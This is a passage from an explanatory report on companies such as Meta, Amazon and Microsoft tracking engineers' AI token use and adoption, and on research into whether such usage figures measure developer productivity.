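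Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, sent mixed signals. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. "Keep doing it," he said. "No limit." But he wrote in an internal memo that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". Cornelißen dates the memo to June 2026, while Long (龙), in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, dates it to April. If April is right, Bosworth rejected token counts as a measure about five months before Meta did so in its guidance for engineers.

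By June Meta's main worry was the cost of AI. Employees had used 73.7 trillion tokens in a little over 30 days, Cornelißen reports, and on June 9 Meta warned about 6,000 of them in a memo that internal AI costs were heading into the billions. The Information noted that Meta had been pushing staff to adopt the tools only weeks earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reports that the company said it was building a platform to track each worker's AI use and spending in real time, set budgets and send automatic alerts about unusual spikes. In July about two dozen people laid off in May sued Meta, arguing that those on medical or family leave could not build up AI use.

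On September 1, 2026, Meta executives Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan sent engineers the guidance that ruled out adoption dashboards and token counts. Under the guidance, Long reports, managers should instead consider the quality and speed of an engineer's work and the difficulty and scope of the problems. Saba and Janardhan also said that agents now helped with 93% of Meta's code changes and that adoption was not a goal in itself. A usage threshold that nearly everyone meets no longer distinguishes engineers, so by then Meta had less to lose by dropping it.

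Meta's formal policy and its employees' beliefs differ most over the label "AI Native". WIRED reported that the new review guidance no longer contained "usage of AI" or the "AI Native" classification, and confirmed the change with three employees who had received the message. According to Cornelißen, Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used such labels in reviews. Both reports may be accurate, because written guidance can include a criterion that no manager applies. But Clayton's denial, as reported, concerns labels and leaves open what Checkpoint did with AI-assisted lines, or with token use, which Long includes among the hundreds of metrics in Meta's performance system.

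Employees had treated the figures as important. Pearl (2026) reports in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* that some of WIRED's sources were relieved that the pressure to use AI constantly had gone. But Meta was also encouraging them, though not requiring them, to try Hatch, an internal agent that uses more tokens than earlier tools. They also expected management to keep wanting proof that they could work with AI.

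### Amazon's KiroRank and the later guidance

Employees also built Amazon's ranking. KiroRank scored staff on their activity in Kiro, the AI coding environment Amazon introduced in July 2025, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Roytburg's *That doesn't sound very healthy* (2026) notes that the Financial Times reported on May 12, 2026 that some Amazon staff were inflating their AI use. Amazon switched KiroRank off before the end of the month.

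Amazon gave more than one reason for closing the KiroRank leaderboard. Its announcement to staff said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools. Employees who spoke to the technology outlet 404 Media suspected that the real causes were cheating and cost, according to *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the tool had been built with "good intentions", according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. He also acknowledged the extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, and asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". An Amazon spokesperson called KiroRank an informal tracker that "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's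 sake", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026), and said that the company tracks tokens to measure costs.

These statements are not fully consistent, since a tracker that achieved its goal of encouraging use was meant to encourage use. None of the reports describes a KiroRank score entering a formal review, but one employee told 404 Media of cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon also had an adoption target of more than 80%, according to The Decoder. Staff therefore had reason to think their figures mattered, whatever Amazon intended KiroRank to do.

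In October 2026, Amazon set out its position on AI use in a revised role guideline for software engineers. Terk Terkowitz, a vice-president and distinguished engineer in its stores business, wrote the guidance, in which Amazon tells engineers to embrace AI but also to recognise when it does not help (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Amazon treats token use, adoption and code activity as useful signals that can add cost or complexity once they become targets (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes*). Tilo (2026) summarised this position in the headline *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*.

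*A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) quotes the memo that Terkowitz wrote to accompany the guideline. He writes that engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should regard that as "a finding, not a failing", write down the reasons, share them with colleagues and take them to their manager. He calls token use and adoption rates deeply flawed measures, although Amazon reports that they correlate well with the outcomes it cares about. But he also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools, and he warns that individuals who don't adopt them are falling behind.

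The tenth percentile is the level of use that the lowest tenth of engineers do not exceed. Amazon could follow that number from month to month without knowing any names, and a rise would show that the lightest users were using AI more. But if Amazon looks up which teams fall below it, the manager of a team of five will know whose figure is low. A tenth of the engineers will also always be in the bottom tenth, however much everyone uses AI. Neely asks whether an engineer who reports that a tool didn't help will also turn up in the group that Amazon is watching, which engineers would want to know before filing such a report.

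### Microsoft's milder course

Less public information is available about Microsoft. Gergely includes it, with Meta and Salesforce, among the large companies where developers burn tokens to meet usage figures that they treat as targets. Microsoft later limited what its engineers can spend on AI tools and told them that maximizing use was not the company's goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. It still wants to be an "AI-first" company, and 404 Media counts it among the last major companies to rein in expensive AI use. The message about maximizing use matters more for evaluation than the limit does, because engineers can't tell from a spending limit whether light use will count against them.

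### Four borderline cases

DORA sees some value in voluntary leaderboards as a fairly low-stakes way to get hesitant developers to explore. But a leaderboard is voluntary only if the people on it chose to be there. Claudeonomics drew on the whole workforce's usage, so employees could appear on it without asking to. It displayed only the top 250, whereas a complete ranking would have shown managers who was at the bottom. A leaderboard is harmless if engineers choose to join it and managers cannot see it. Once a manager can look someone up, it matters little who built the leaderboard or why.

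Some employers let managers see a dashboard but tell them to ignore it in reviews. Meta may now be doing this, if it has built the real-time tracking platform it announced in June and is keeping the promise it made in September. The instruction has some force, because a manager who mentions token counts in a calibration meeting breaks a written rule that an engineer can cite in an appeal. But a manager who knows that an engineer is in the bottom tenth for AI use may still read an average year of work as a poor one, without noticing the influence or mentioning it to anyone, and the engineer has no way to check. Taking the figures off the manager's screen would protect engineers better, although an administrator could still download them.

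A minimum-use rule is algorithmic management even if the employer doesn't rank workers. The employer directs the work by naming a tool, records who used it, and passes or fails each person. When those who fail are fined, as at the Chinese medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied, the employer is also using the data to discipline workers. A group target such as Amazon's 80% is a weaker form of algorithmic management. The company needs only totals to see whether it has reached the target, but managers who fall short will want to know which people to persuade.

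Token budgets mostly fall outside algorithmic management. According to a report in The Register that Cornelißen summarises, the software company Red Hat has limited each developer to $300 of tokens a month since early September 2026, and developers can't pass unused budget to colleagues. This restricts what engineers can do, which Kellogg and colleagues would class as direction, but a flat cap doesn't compare one engineer with another. Cornelißen considers such a cap more honest than a ranking because it is openly about money.

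A budget becomes a form of evaluation when its size depends on merit or when spending too little looks bad. Munis reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has suggested both. He imagined giving engineers tokens worth about half their base pay on top of their salary. He also said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, which would make the budget a minimum-use rule.

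### What research on monitoring finds

Employers have tracked workers electronically for decades, especially in call centres. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 independent samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and it found that monitoring increases stress whatever form it takes. Workers' attitudes were better when employers monitored more openly and less invasively, a result the researchers had already reported in a 2020 draft, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*.

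Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) also found much the same averages in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, which drew 233 effects from 70 samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was near zero (−0.01). Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10). If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

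Although the average effect is zero, monitoring may help in some settings. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that call centre employees whose employer assessed them more often did better on measures of call quality. Frequent assessment may have improved their work, perhaps because they learned of their mistakes sooner. But the study was observational, so the difference may instead reflect better-run teams checking more often.

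These findings concern performance, but Meta and Amazon at first wanted adoption. Gong and colleagues found that requiring AI use and monitoring it can raise adoption. An employer that monitors AI use can therefore reach its adoption target while seeing no change in the work and some added stress.

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* found that evaluation tools were highly prevalent only in the United States, where Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have their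 headquarters. Managers generally thought the tools improved their decisions, but they also worried about unclear accountability. TUAC finds the same results alarming and says workers have too little protection. The survey can't settle that disagreement because the OECD questioned managers rather than the workers they manage. The 90% figure also includes any firm with at least one tool, so a company that only schedules shifts by software counts the same as one that ranks its staff.

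Software engineers differ from most of the workers in this research. A call-centre supervisor who listens to a call is judging the job itself and can tell the employee how to improve. A token count covers only one tool that the engineer may have used, and a technology leader quoted by LeadDev points out that tokens alone reflect very little of an engineer's day. The gains that Bhave found in call centres are therefore unlikely to carry over. A warehouse employer that tracks the time between parcels can at least see the pace of the work, even if a faster pace strains workers, but engineers' tasks vary too much for any comparable figure.

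The result on stress is more likely to apply, because Ravid and colleagues found it regardless of how employers monitored. The effect could be weaker among engineers, who are often well paid and find new jobs more easily than warehouse workers. They are also used to having their work recorded, since every commit carries a name and a time. But engineers commonly choose their own tools and methods, and a usage mandate limits that choice as well as recording whether they comply.

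The evidence on how engineers are affected is so far mostly testimony. Emily Nakashima, who leads engineering at the software company Honeycomb, told LeadDev that measuring AI's impact raises a lot of fear across software companies because people worry about what it means for their jobs. The relief that some Meta employees described to WIRED fits her account, though these were employees who chose to talk to a reporter. Meta had also cut jobs that spring, so nobody can say how much of the strain came from the token counts rather than the layoffs.

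## The dispute over measuring software developers' productivity

The employer's second premise is that usage data reflect output or skill. Testing this premise requires some agreement on what an engineer's output is, and the software industry still disagrees about that after decades of argument.

### Why output is hard to define

A factory that makes twice as many toasters with the same staff has doubled its productivity, but Fenton, Kropf and Lumma explain in *How to empower software delivery teams as a business leader*, a DORA guide, that software is different. If ten lines of code earn a company $10, nobody should expect a thousand lines to earn $1,000, and extra code can even reduce revenue by making the product more complex. Engineers have to read, test and repair code for as long as the product is in use, so every line they write also creates future work. The computer scientist Edsger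 Dijkstra argued in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) that anyone who counts lines should treat them as "lines spent" rather than "lines produced".

Sometimes a developer's best contribution is to delete code. *SLOC as a target* (Gromnitsky, 2022) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Rob Pike, a Bell Labs programmer, tells a story about Tom Cargill, a researcher there who took a year off from research to join a development group. Cargill noticed that one subsystem did almost nothing that other parts of the system didn't already do. He spent a few months making it completely redundant and then deleted all 15,000 lines, which delighted his colleagues. At his performance review he learned that management measured productivity in lines of code, so his own productivity was negative, and so was his whole group's. The anecdote is old, but deleting code lowers a line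 count whether or not Pike remembered the details correctly. Claude Code's daily totals include lines removed, so they would record Cargill's deletions today, but a manager who ranked engineers by lines accepted would still put him near the bottom.

Engineers also share their work in ways that are hard to divide up. In *The Worst Programmer I Know*, the programmer Dan North describes a bank that rated developers by story points, which are estimates of a task's size, credited to whoever signs up for it. Tim Mackinnon, a member of North's team, scored zero week after week because he never signed up for tasks and instead spent his days pairing, or working with colleagues on theirs. The manager asked North to have Mackinnon replaced. North refused and invited the manager to watch the team. Mackinnon stayed, and the team stopped tracking individual figures and tracked its joint results instead.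 Nobody measured how the team would have done without him, so the evidence of his value is North's judgement, but his score of zero clearly reflected how the bank assigned credit.

The value of a developer's work also appears late, if at all. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues (2021), in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, describe several ways that high output can fail to produce value. A developer who writes a lot of code may write bad code, good code may be of no use to customers, and a feature that customers love may do nothing for the business. Even a business result that can be traced to one developer may mainly reflect who got the promising assignment. A firm that rates engineers every six or twelve months will often have to do so before it knows what their work was worth.

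### Lines of code

Managers keep returning to lines of code because they are easy to count and available for every engineer. Dijkstra objected that the measure encourages dull, padded code, and few people now defend it openly. Even the consultancy McKinsey, which supports measuring individual developers, warns in *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* (2023) against overly simple measures such as lines or commits. If a company counts commits, for example, developers may split the same work into more commits.

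The idea has come back with AI. Ankit Jain, who founded a community for senior engineers, told LeadDev that counting tokens returns the industry to the days of measuring lines of code. He nevertheless suggests combining token use with lines of code shipped, which suggests that companies have few alternatives. Agents have made lines of code an even weaker measure, because an engineer can now add a thousand lines with one instruction.

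### DORA's measures of delivery

DORA gets round the problem of dividing credit by measuring how well a team delivers changes to one application. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines five measures. Three concern throughput:

- change lead time, from the moment a developer commits a change until it is running for users;
- deployment frequency, or how often the team releases changes;
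- failed deployment recovery time, or how long the team takes to recover from a release that needs urgent repair.

The other two measures concern instability. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, and the deployment rework rate is the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. If a team deploys 40 times in a month, and four deployments need urgent repair while six are unplanned responses to incidents, its fail rate is 10% and its rework rate is 15%. According to IBM, DORA added the rework rate in 2024, so older accounts list only four measures.

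A team can't easily improve its figures by rushing, because careless releases raise the failure rate. DORA has found that speed and stability usually go together, and that its measures predict organizational performance and staff well-being. This evidence makes DORA's approach the best supported of the main ones, although it doesn't prove that better delivery causes better results.

None of this applies to individual developers. Fenton and colleagues state that delivery performance "is not an individual measure", and they give the example of a developer whose commits look slow only because reviewers take days to read them. Harvey also warns teams against turning the measures into goals, comparing very different applications and competing with one another. Some companies still put DORA's team measures on personal scorecards. LeadDev attributes this misuse to low trust, saying that managers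 who need to justify headcount and budgets use whatever data they have. It says the same process leads to token leaderboards.

### SPACE and its warning against single measures

SPACE stands for five dimensions of productivity: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Forsgren and colleagues proposed it because no single measure covers all five. They advise companies to choose measures from at least three dimensions, including at least one based on asking developers directly. A company that tracks commits, pull requests and coding time covers only activity.

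Activity is the easiest dimension to count and, according to Forsgren and colleagues, the easiest to misread. A developer's commits may rise because the company has bought better tools, or because the developer is working nights to make up for bad planning. Forsgren and colleagues therefore say that companies should never use activity counts alone to reward or penalize developers. They recommend combining measures that are in tension with each other. For instance, a team that counts code reviews could also assess how thoughtful they are, so that developers gain nothing by rushing. They also advise reporting only anonymous results for teams or larger groups, while letting developers opt in to an analysis of their own work.

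Prompts, acceptances, lines and tokens are all activity measures under this classification, so a dashboard with ten such columns still covers one dimension. Meta's Checkpoint platform, with its wider mix of data, may well have covered three dimensions, but it would still have broken the rule against reporting on individuals.

SPACE gives a manager less help with the rating itself. Forsgren and colleagues offer example measures but no formula for weighing them, so a manager in a calibration meeting still has to decide how to combine the five dimensions into one grade.

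### McKinsey's proposal and the reply

McKinsey's proposal keeps the DORA and SPACE measures and adds others, two of which focus on individuals. "Contribution analysis" estimates what each person contributes to the team's list of work, using records from task-tracking software such as Jira that McKinsey adjusts with its own algorithm. The "talent capability score" summarizes each person's knowledge and skills. McKinsey also compares the time developers spend in the "inner loop" of coding, building and testing with the time they spend in the "outer loop" of integrating and releasing code. It says top technology companies aim for developers to spend up to 70% of their time in the inner loop.

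McKinsey's most persuasive examples are problems that companies noticed only after looking at individual data. One client found that newly hired developers were contributing little and revised its onboarding and mentoring. Another found a concentration of novices and used tailored training to move 30% of its developers up a level within six months. McKinsey reports that nearly 20 companies have used its approach and that early results include a 20 to 30% fall in defects reported by customers. It does not compare these companies with similar ones that did not use the approach, so the fall may have other causes.

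One of McKinsey's success stories is a company that found its most talented developers were spending "excessive time" in design sessions and managing dependencies between teams, so it reorganized their roles to let them write more code. This would worry Dan North. The developers may have been wasting their time, but a record of completed tasks can't distinguish a developer stuck in pointless meetings from one who, like Mackinnon, makes everyone else's work better.

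Two weeks later, Kent Beck, a programmer with 40 years' experience, and Gergely Orosz, the newsletter writer who also reported on token spending at Shopify and Salesforce, published a two-part reply. They accept McKinsey's starting point. Beck recalls a meeting at which the sales managers gave their targets, shortfalls and plans for catching up, while the engineers reported that they had shipped one feature and were slightly behind on another project. Engineering often costs more than sales, so a chief executive has good reason to be dissatisfied. Beck and Orosz argue that if engineering leaders refuse to answer, the chief executive will hire McKinsey instead.

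Their main objection is that measuring work changes it. If a company measured only profit, everyone would work towards the same end, but nobody could tell who had contributed what. Measuring each person's activity helps show who did what, but people then work to improve their figures. Beck saw this at Facebook, where he helped introduce surveys of how developers felt about their work. For a year the surveys gave useful feedback. Then the company computed an overall score, the score began to appear in performance reviews, and finally raising it became a goal. Managers offered engineers good ratings in return for top marks on the survey, and directors cut teams with poor scores whether or not the cuts made sense. The company ended up knowing less about how its developers felt than when it began.

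Measuring results instead of activity doesn't remove the problem. Beck and Orosz describe a star salesperson who held back willing customers until the end of the quarter in case a target was in danger, and a recruiter who persuaded every candidate to sign, partly by promising some of them bonuses ten times what they later received. They don't expect anyone to find an engineering equivalent of ice hockey's "plus-minus", the goals a team scores minus those it concedes while a given player is on the ice. Hockey teams play often, for a fixed time, with an agreed score, and software projects have none of these. Beck says measuring a developer's productivity is "Not possible", although he strongly supports accountability and would like teams to deliver something customers value every week.

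McKinsey and its critics, Beck and Orosz, both reject lines of code as a measure of productivity and accept that a team's delivery figures can't be used to rate one person. They disagree about whether a company can collect individual figures for coaching without eventually using them to decide rewards. Beck and Orosz have the stronger argument on ratings, because McKinsey's success stories are about better tools, training and onboarding, and none shows a company judging its engineers more accurately.

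### From effort to impact

Beck and Orosz divide software work into four stages. Effort is the work itself, such as planning and coding. Output is what the work produces, such as a feature, its code and its design documents. Outcome is a change in customers' behaviour, for instance fewer people getting stuck while signing up. Impact is the value that returns to the company, such as revenue, feedback or referrals. The usage measures described so far all belong to the first two stages.

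| Stage | Usage measures |
|---|---|
| Effort | Active days, active time, prompts and requests, suggestions shown, acceptances, acceptance rate, tokens, credits |
| Output | Lines suggested, added or accepted; AI's share of finished code; commits; pull requests |
| Outcome | None |
| Impact | None |

Several of these metrics fit their assigned categories only loosely. Suggestions shown and lines suggested count what the tool did, even if the engineer ignored it. Tokens mostly measure the model's work, and a stuck agent keeps consuming them while its user is away. The acceptance rate is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much work anyone did. Lines accepted include lines deleted later, so they count as output only provisionally. AI's share of finished code measures how someone produced the code, not how much there is. An engineer who merges ten lines, all written by an agent, has a share of 100%.

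Product names can obscure the difference between output and impact. The multiplier on GitHub's "impact" dashboard is based on merged pull requests, so it measures output. Beck and Orosz class all of DORA's measures as outcome or impact, but a deployment is something a team produces, so by their definitions it looks more like output unless it changes how customers behave.

The scale doesn't rule out using an early measure as a stand-in for a later one, but the employer has to show evidence that the two move together. Beck and Orosz note that companies don't judge salespeople by how many emails they send, and a token count is a measure of the same kind.

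### How AI has changed the question

In 2023 developers did not expect AI to change how employers judged them. GitHub had an agency survey 500 developers at American companies with more than 1,000 staff, and 92% said they used AI coding tools at work. Orosz reports in *An explosion in software engineers using AI coding tools* that their views on how managers should evaluate them if they used such tools were almost identical to their views on evaluation in general, but he complains that GitHub published only part of the data. By the end of 2025 Meta had told its staff that AI-driven impact would be a core expectation.

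Two reasonable measures of an AI assistant's benefit, developers' satisfaction and the time they say they save, can give very different results. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so differences in time saved account for only about 12% of the differences in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied with a saving of about half an hour or less, while more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied. Chen and colleagues also considered using acceptance rates but could not obtain them reliably for all engineers. An employer that wanted to rate everyone by acceptance rates would face the same gaps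 in the data.

They then interviewed 11 staff and drew out six factors that matter when judging what AI does for productivity:

- whether developers can solve more problems without asking colleagues or searching the web;
- frustration and mental load;
- how fast, and how well, they complete tasks;
- how easy their code is for others to review;
- whether their technical expertise grows;
- whether they feel the work is theirs and know it well enough to fix it.

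Neither DORA nor SPACE covers the first factor or the last two, and the last two take the longest to show. One manager worried that new team members would simply accept the AI's code once they saw that it worked. A developer argued that ownership matters when live systems fail, because whoever wrote most of the code knows where to look. A team can have a high acceptance count this quarter while losing ground on both factors. The study covers a single bank, where developers mainly had Copilot, and excludes agents, so it can show that these factors exist but not how much each one matters elsewhere.

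AI has also changed developers' work. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, sent professional engineers a questionnaire in October 2024 and another six months later. The first had 158 eligible respondents and the second 101, and 95 people answered both. In the second questionnaire, 82% said they spent less time writing code with an AI assistant. Vella and Blincoe also averaged each person's ratings for checking tasks (reviewing, testing and debugging) and subtracted the average for creating tasks (designing, writing and restructuring code). This difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53 on five-point ratings, a modest but statistically significant shift towards checking.

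However, respondents did not report much extra reviewing or testing. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the time goes into work outside the usual categories, which they call supervisory engineering work. It includes directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. This is their interpretation of written answers that one researcher, a practising engineer, sorted into themes. The data are all self-reported, and the sample leaves out people who tried AI and gave it up. The study also predates much of the spread of agents, which leave engineers with even less code to type and more to check, so the shift is probably larger by now.

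Usage counts are a poor measure of this supervisory work, and engineers who do it well sometimes score lower. An engineer who explains a task so clearly that the agent gets it right the first time adds one prompt to the record, while a colleague who needs five attempts adds five and uses more tokens. If the agent then proposes a 300-line change that would expose customers' data, an engineer who reads and rejects it has no accepted lines and a lower acceptance rate, while one who approves it unread has 300 more accepted lines. Anthropic's estimate of AI-written code excludes heavily edited lines, so the work of an engineer who cuts the change to 60 lines and rewrites most of them may not appear in it. Claude Code's active-time counter comes closest to recording supervisory work because it includes reading time, but it can't show whether the reader noticed anything.

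A staff engineer at a large technology company described to LeadDev a scheme meant to credit engineers for directing AI. It places them on four levels, from asking the AI one-off questions to writing detailed specifications for several agents and checking the specifications more than the code. These levels are closer to the skill Vella and Blincoe describe than any token count. But the scheme still measures how people work, and an engineer whose tasks don't suit agents could do excellent work at level one.

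### The case for measuring anyway

An employer that stops using productivity data still has to rate people, and its ratings then depend on whom managers happen to notice and like. McKinsey says that as remote work becomes normal, companies will need broad, objective measurements to maintain confidence in it. Peer opinion is also biased. Forsgren and colleagues cite research showing that women receive more negative and fewer positive comments on their code than men do. Beck and Orosz say that a hands-on manager can immediately name the best and worst performers, but a manager can make that judgment quickly and confidently and still be wrong.

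Even North's story gives a reason to collect data. Mackinnon kept his job because a respected colleague had watched him work and was willing to refuse an order. An engineer who helped others just as much but had nobody to speak up would probably have lost the job. A record of finished projects, or of reviews that colleagues found useful, could be that engineer's only protection against being overlooked.

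The defence is strongest for figures that describe the work itself. Usage data would not have protected Mackinnon either. When he worked at a colleague's keyboard, an assistant would have logged every prompt under the colleague's name, so the bank would have made the same mistake even with a neutral count and no prejudiced manager.

Companies also need some data for reasons other than rating people, since they spend millions on AI tools and want to know whether anyone uses them. Angie Jones, a former vice-president of engineering at the payments company Block, told LeadDev that token counts helped her track adoption early on. Once adoption was clear, she dropped them because they did not measure productivity.

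Emily Nakashima's company, Honeycomb, asks engineers to report how AI has changed their work. She says their reports match what she sees in the work fairly well, and she would like managers to add a report for each team. She also says that self-reporting needs a lot of trust, which many large companies lack, and it can favour people who are good at describing their achievements. Beck advises executives to stop hiding behind data, ask for explanations that make sense to them and own their conclusions. That would make it clear who is responsible for a rating, but a biased manager could follow the advice fully and still give biased ratings.

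## Whether usage data predict an engineer's output

Even without an agreed definition of output, an employer could defend usage data by showing that engineers with higher figures also produce more of something it values, such as finished code. Researchers have found weak links of this kind for both acceptance rates and token spend.

### The 2022 study behind the acceptance rate

GitHub's own researchers did much to establish the acceptance rate as a metric. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 people trying Copilot before its release, and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage records. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

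Of all the usage measures Ziegler and colleagues tried, the acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with how productive developers felt, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The correlation was 0.11 for the number of suggestions accepted and 0.01 for the number shown. The researchers had expected measures of how many suggestions stayed in the code to be a better sign of productivity than measures of acceptance, but these also had weaker correlations. They concluded that a suggestion can help as a rough draft even if the developer then rewrites it.

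Ziegler and colleagues did not measure developers' output. They acknowledge that a developer may be pleased with the tool without finishing tasks any sooner, and they cite an experiment in which this happened. Fewer than 12% of the people they emailed gave a usable response.

A more basic problem for ranking engineers is that the survey asked people to compare themselves with and without Copilot, not with their colleagues. A slow engineer whom Copilot helps a great deal would score higher than a very fast one whom it barely helps. Even if usage data correlated perfectly with this score, they would show who benefits most from the tool, not necessarily who produces the most.

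Ziegler and colleagues recommend the acceptance rate for evaluating Copilot, but only within limits. It works for comparing small changes to the model. But if GitHub cut every suggestion in half and offered the halves in turn, the rate would probably rise without helping anyone. The rate was also higher in Python and JavaScript than in TypeScript, so an engineer's score depends partly on the language their team uses.

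### Token spend at JetBrains

In November 2026, researchers from two American universities and JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, published a more direct test, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, which compares the tokens engineers used with the code they committed. JetBrains sends its coding agents' requests through an internal gateway that counts tokens. The researchers matched these counts to the commits of 404 engineers over five weeks, from June 29 to August 2, 2026, for a total of 1,827 engineer-weeks (one engineer's work in one week). Their main measure of output was the number of commits. They also tried lines changed, days with a commit and commits linked to a reported bug, but had no data on pull requests, code quality, reviewing or design. JetBrains had set no spending target, so engineers had little reason to inflate their token counts.

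One of their questions was whether an engineer uses more tokens in a week with more output. They modelled it as follows:

expected tokens = exp(engineer's usual level + d × log(commits) + week effect)

The first term accounts for whatever stays the same about a person, such as role or habits, and the last accounts for whatever affects everyone in a given week, such as the release of a new model. The coefficient d is the percentage by which tokens rise when commits rise by 1%. If tokens rose in proportion to commits, d would be 1. The estimate was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.32. Doubling the commits was associated with about 20% more tokens (2 to the power of 0.26 is about 1.2).

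An employer with a token dashboard needs to predict output from token use. In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits.

Commit counts are a rough measure of a week's work, which pulls d towards zero. Correcting for this with the number of lines changed raised d to 0.48, still less than half of what proportional spending would give. A delay between spending and results doesn't explain the gap either, because the link between tokens and commits was strongest on the same day and had disappeared after about four working days.

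Comparing engineers gave a similar result, with those who used twice as many tokens making about 8% more commits. The researchers also divided all the engineer-weeks into fifths by number of commits. Within each fifth, the 90th percentile of token spend was 39 to 240 times the 10th. Two engineers with about the same number of commits in a week could therefore be at opposite ends of a token leaderboard.

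Token use is stable, which employers want in a measure. The researchers ranked engineers by their total tokens in odd weeks and again in even weeks, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. But a measure can be stable without being valid. Commits and the other output measures explained 38% of the differences in spend between engineers and 13% of the week-to-week changes in an individual engineer's spend. Knowing an engineer's role and team did not help explain spend. The stable factor seems to be how much a person likes to work through agents.

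Some of that work never becomes a commit. JetBrains also ran an anonymous survey in which technical staff evaluated the two main coding agents. In 89% of evaluations, they had used the agent that week for something other than coding, such as analysing data, research or planning. The researchers estimate that up to about two fifths of all tokens did not vary with commits. That share may include both a prototype that saved the company from a bad design and hours in which an agent made no progress, and token counts do not distinguish between them.

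A further 178 engineers worked on the same products but had no recorded agent use. In the seven weeks before the study, they made a median of 65 commits, against 52 for the agent users. The difference could be chance (p = 0.08), and some of these engineers may have used chatbots that the gateway does not record. A ranking by token use would still have put all 178 in joint last place.

The study covers five weeks at one company, JetBrains, and the link between token use and commits could be stronger elsewhere. JetBrains builds AI coding tools, so some of its engineers may use tokens to test them, which would weaken the link. Its engineers also work on old, established code, where AI may help less. But use was voluntary, and a target would probably weaken the link by adding tokens that nobody needed. Because use was voluntary, the 10% is also not a forecast of what would happen if an employer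 made engineers use twice as many tokens.

Other figures are consistent with this. The researchers calculate that using ten times as many tokens goes with about 30% more commits among JetBrains engineers and about 40% more output in data from Jellyfish, a company that sells engineering analytics.

### Why daily users merge more

DX, another analytics company, reports a pattern that looks much better for the employer. DX's *AI-assisted engineering* compares the pull requests of more than 51,000 developers from July to October 2025. Reock repeats the comparison for October 2025 to February 2026 in DX's next report, which has the same title.

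| Use of AI tools | Median pull requests merged per week, July–October 2025 | October 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Weekly | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Monthly | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| None | 1.4 | 1.5 |

In both periods, daily users merged about 50% more pull requests than monthly users. The change between the periods is less certain, because Reock's figures for the previous quarter differ slightly from those DX published at the time. An employer could easily read the table as proof that heavy users are better engineers, or that heavy use makes engineers better. GitHub's impact dashboard could be read the same way, because it divides the pull requests of engaged users by those of passive users.

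DX calls the pattern a correlation, and much of it could arise because the people in each group already differed in other ways. An engineer who writes code every day has more chances to use an assistant and to merge pull requests than one who spends half the week in meetings. Developers at small companies use AI most often, and small companies also tend to ship code more often. Senior engineers use AI less than junior ones and spend more time reviewing and mentoring.

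DX's own survey also makes it hard to credit AI with the whole gap. In the first period, daily users said AI had written 24% of the code they merged, and monthly users said just over 20%. That difference is small compared with 50% more pull requests, although AI can help in ways other than writing code.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined which Microsoft engineers began using Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week before the rollout had 34% higher odds of trying it than engineers who had created none. Because of this selection, comparing users with non-users afterwards would have attributed to the agent some differences in output that existed before the rollout.

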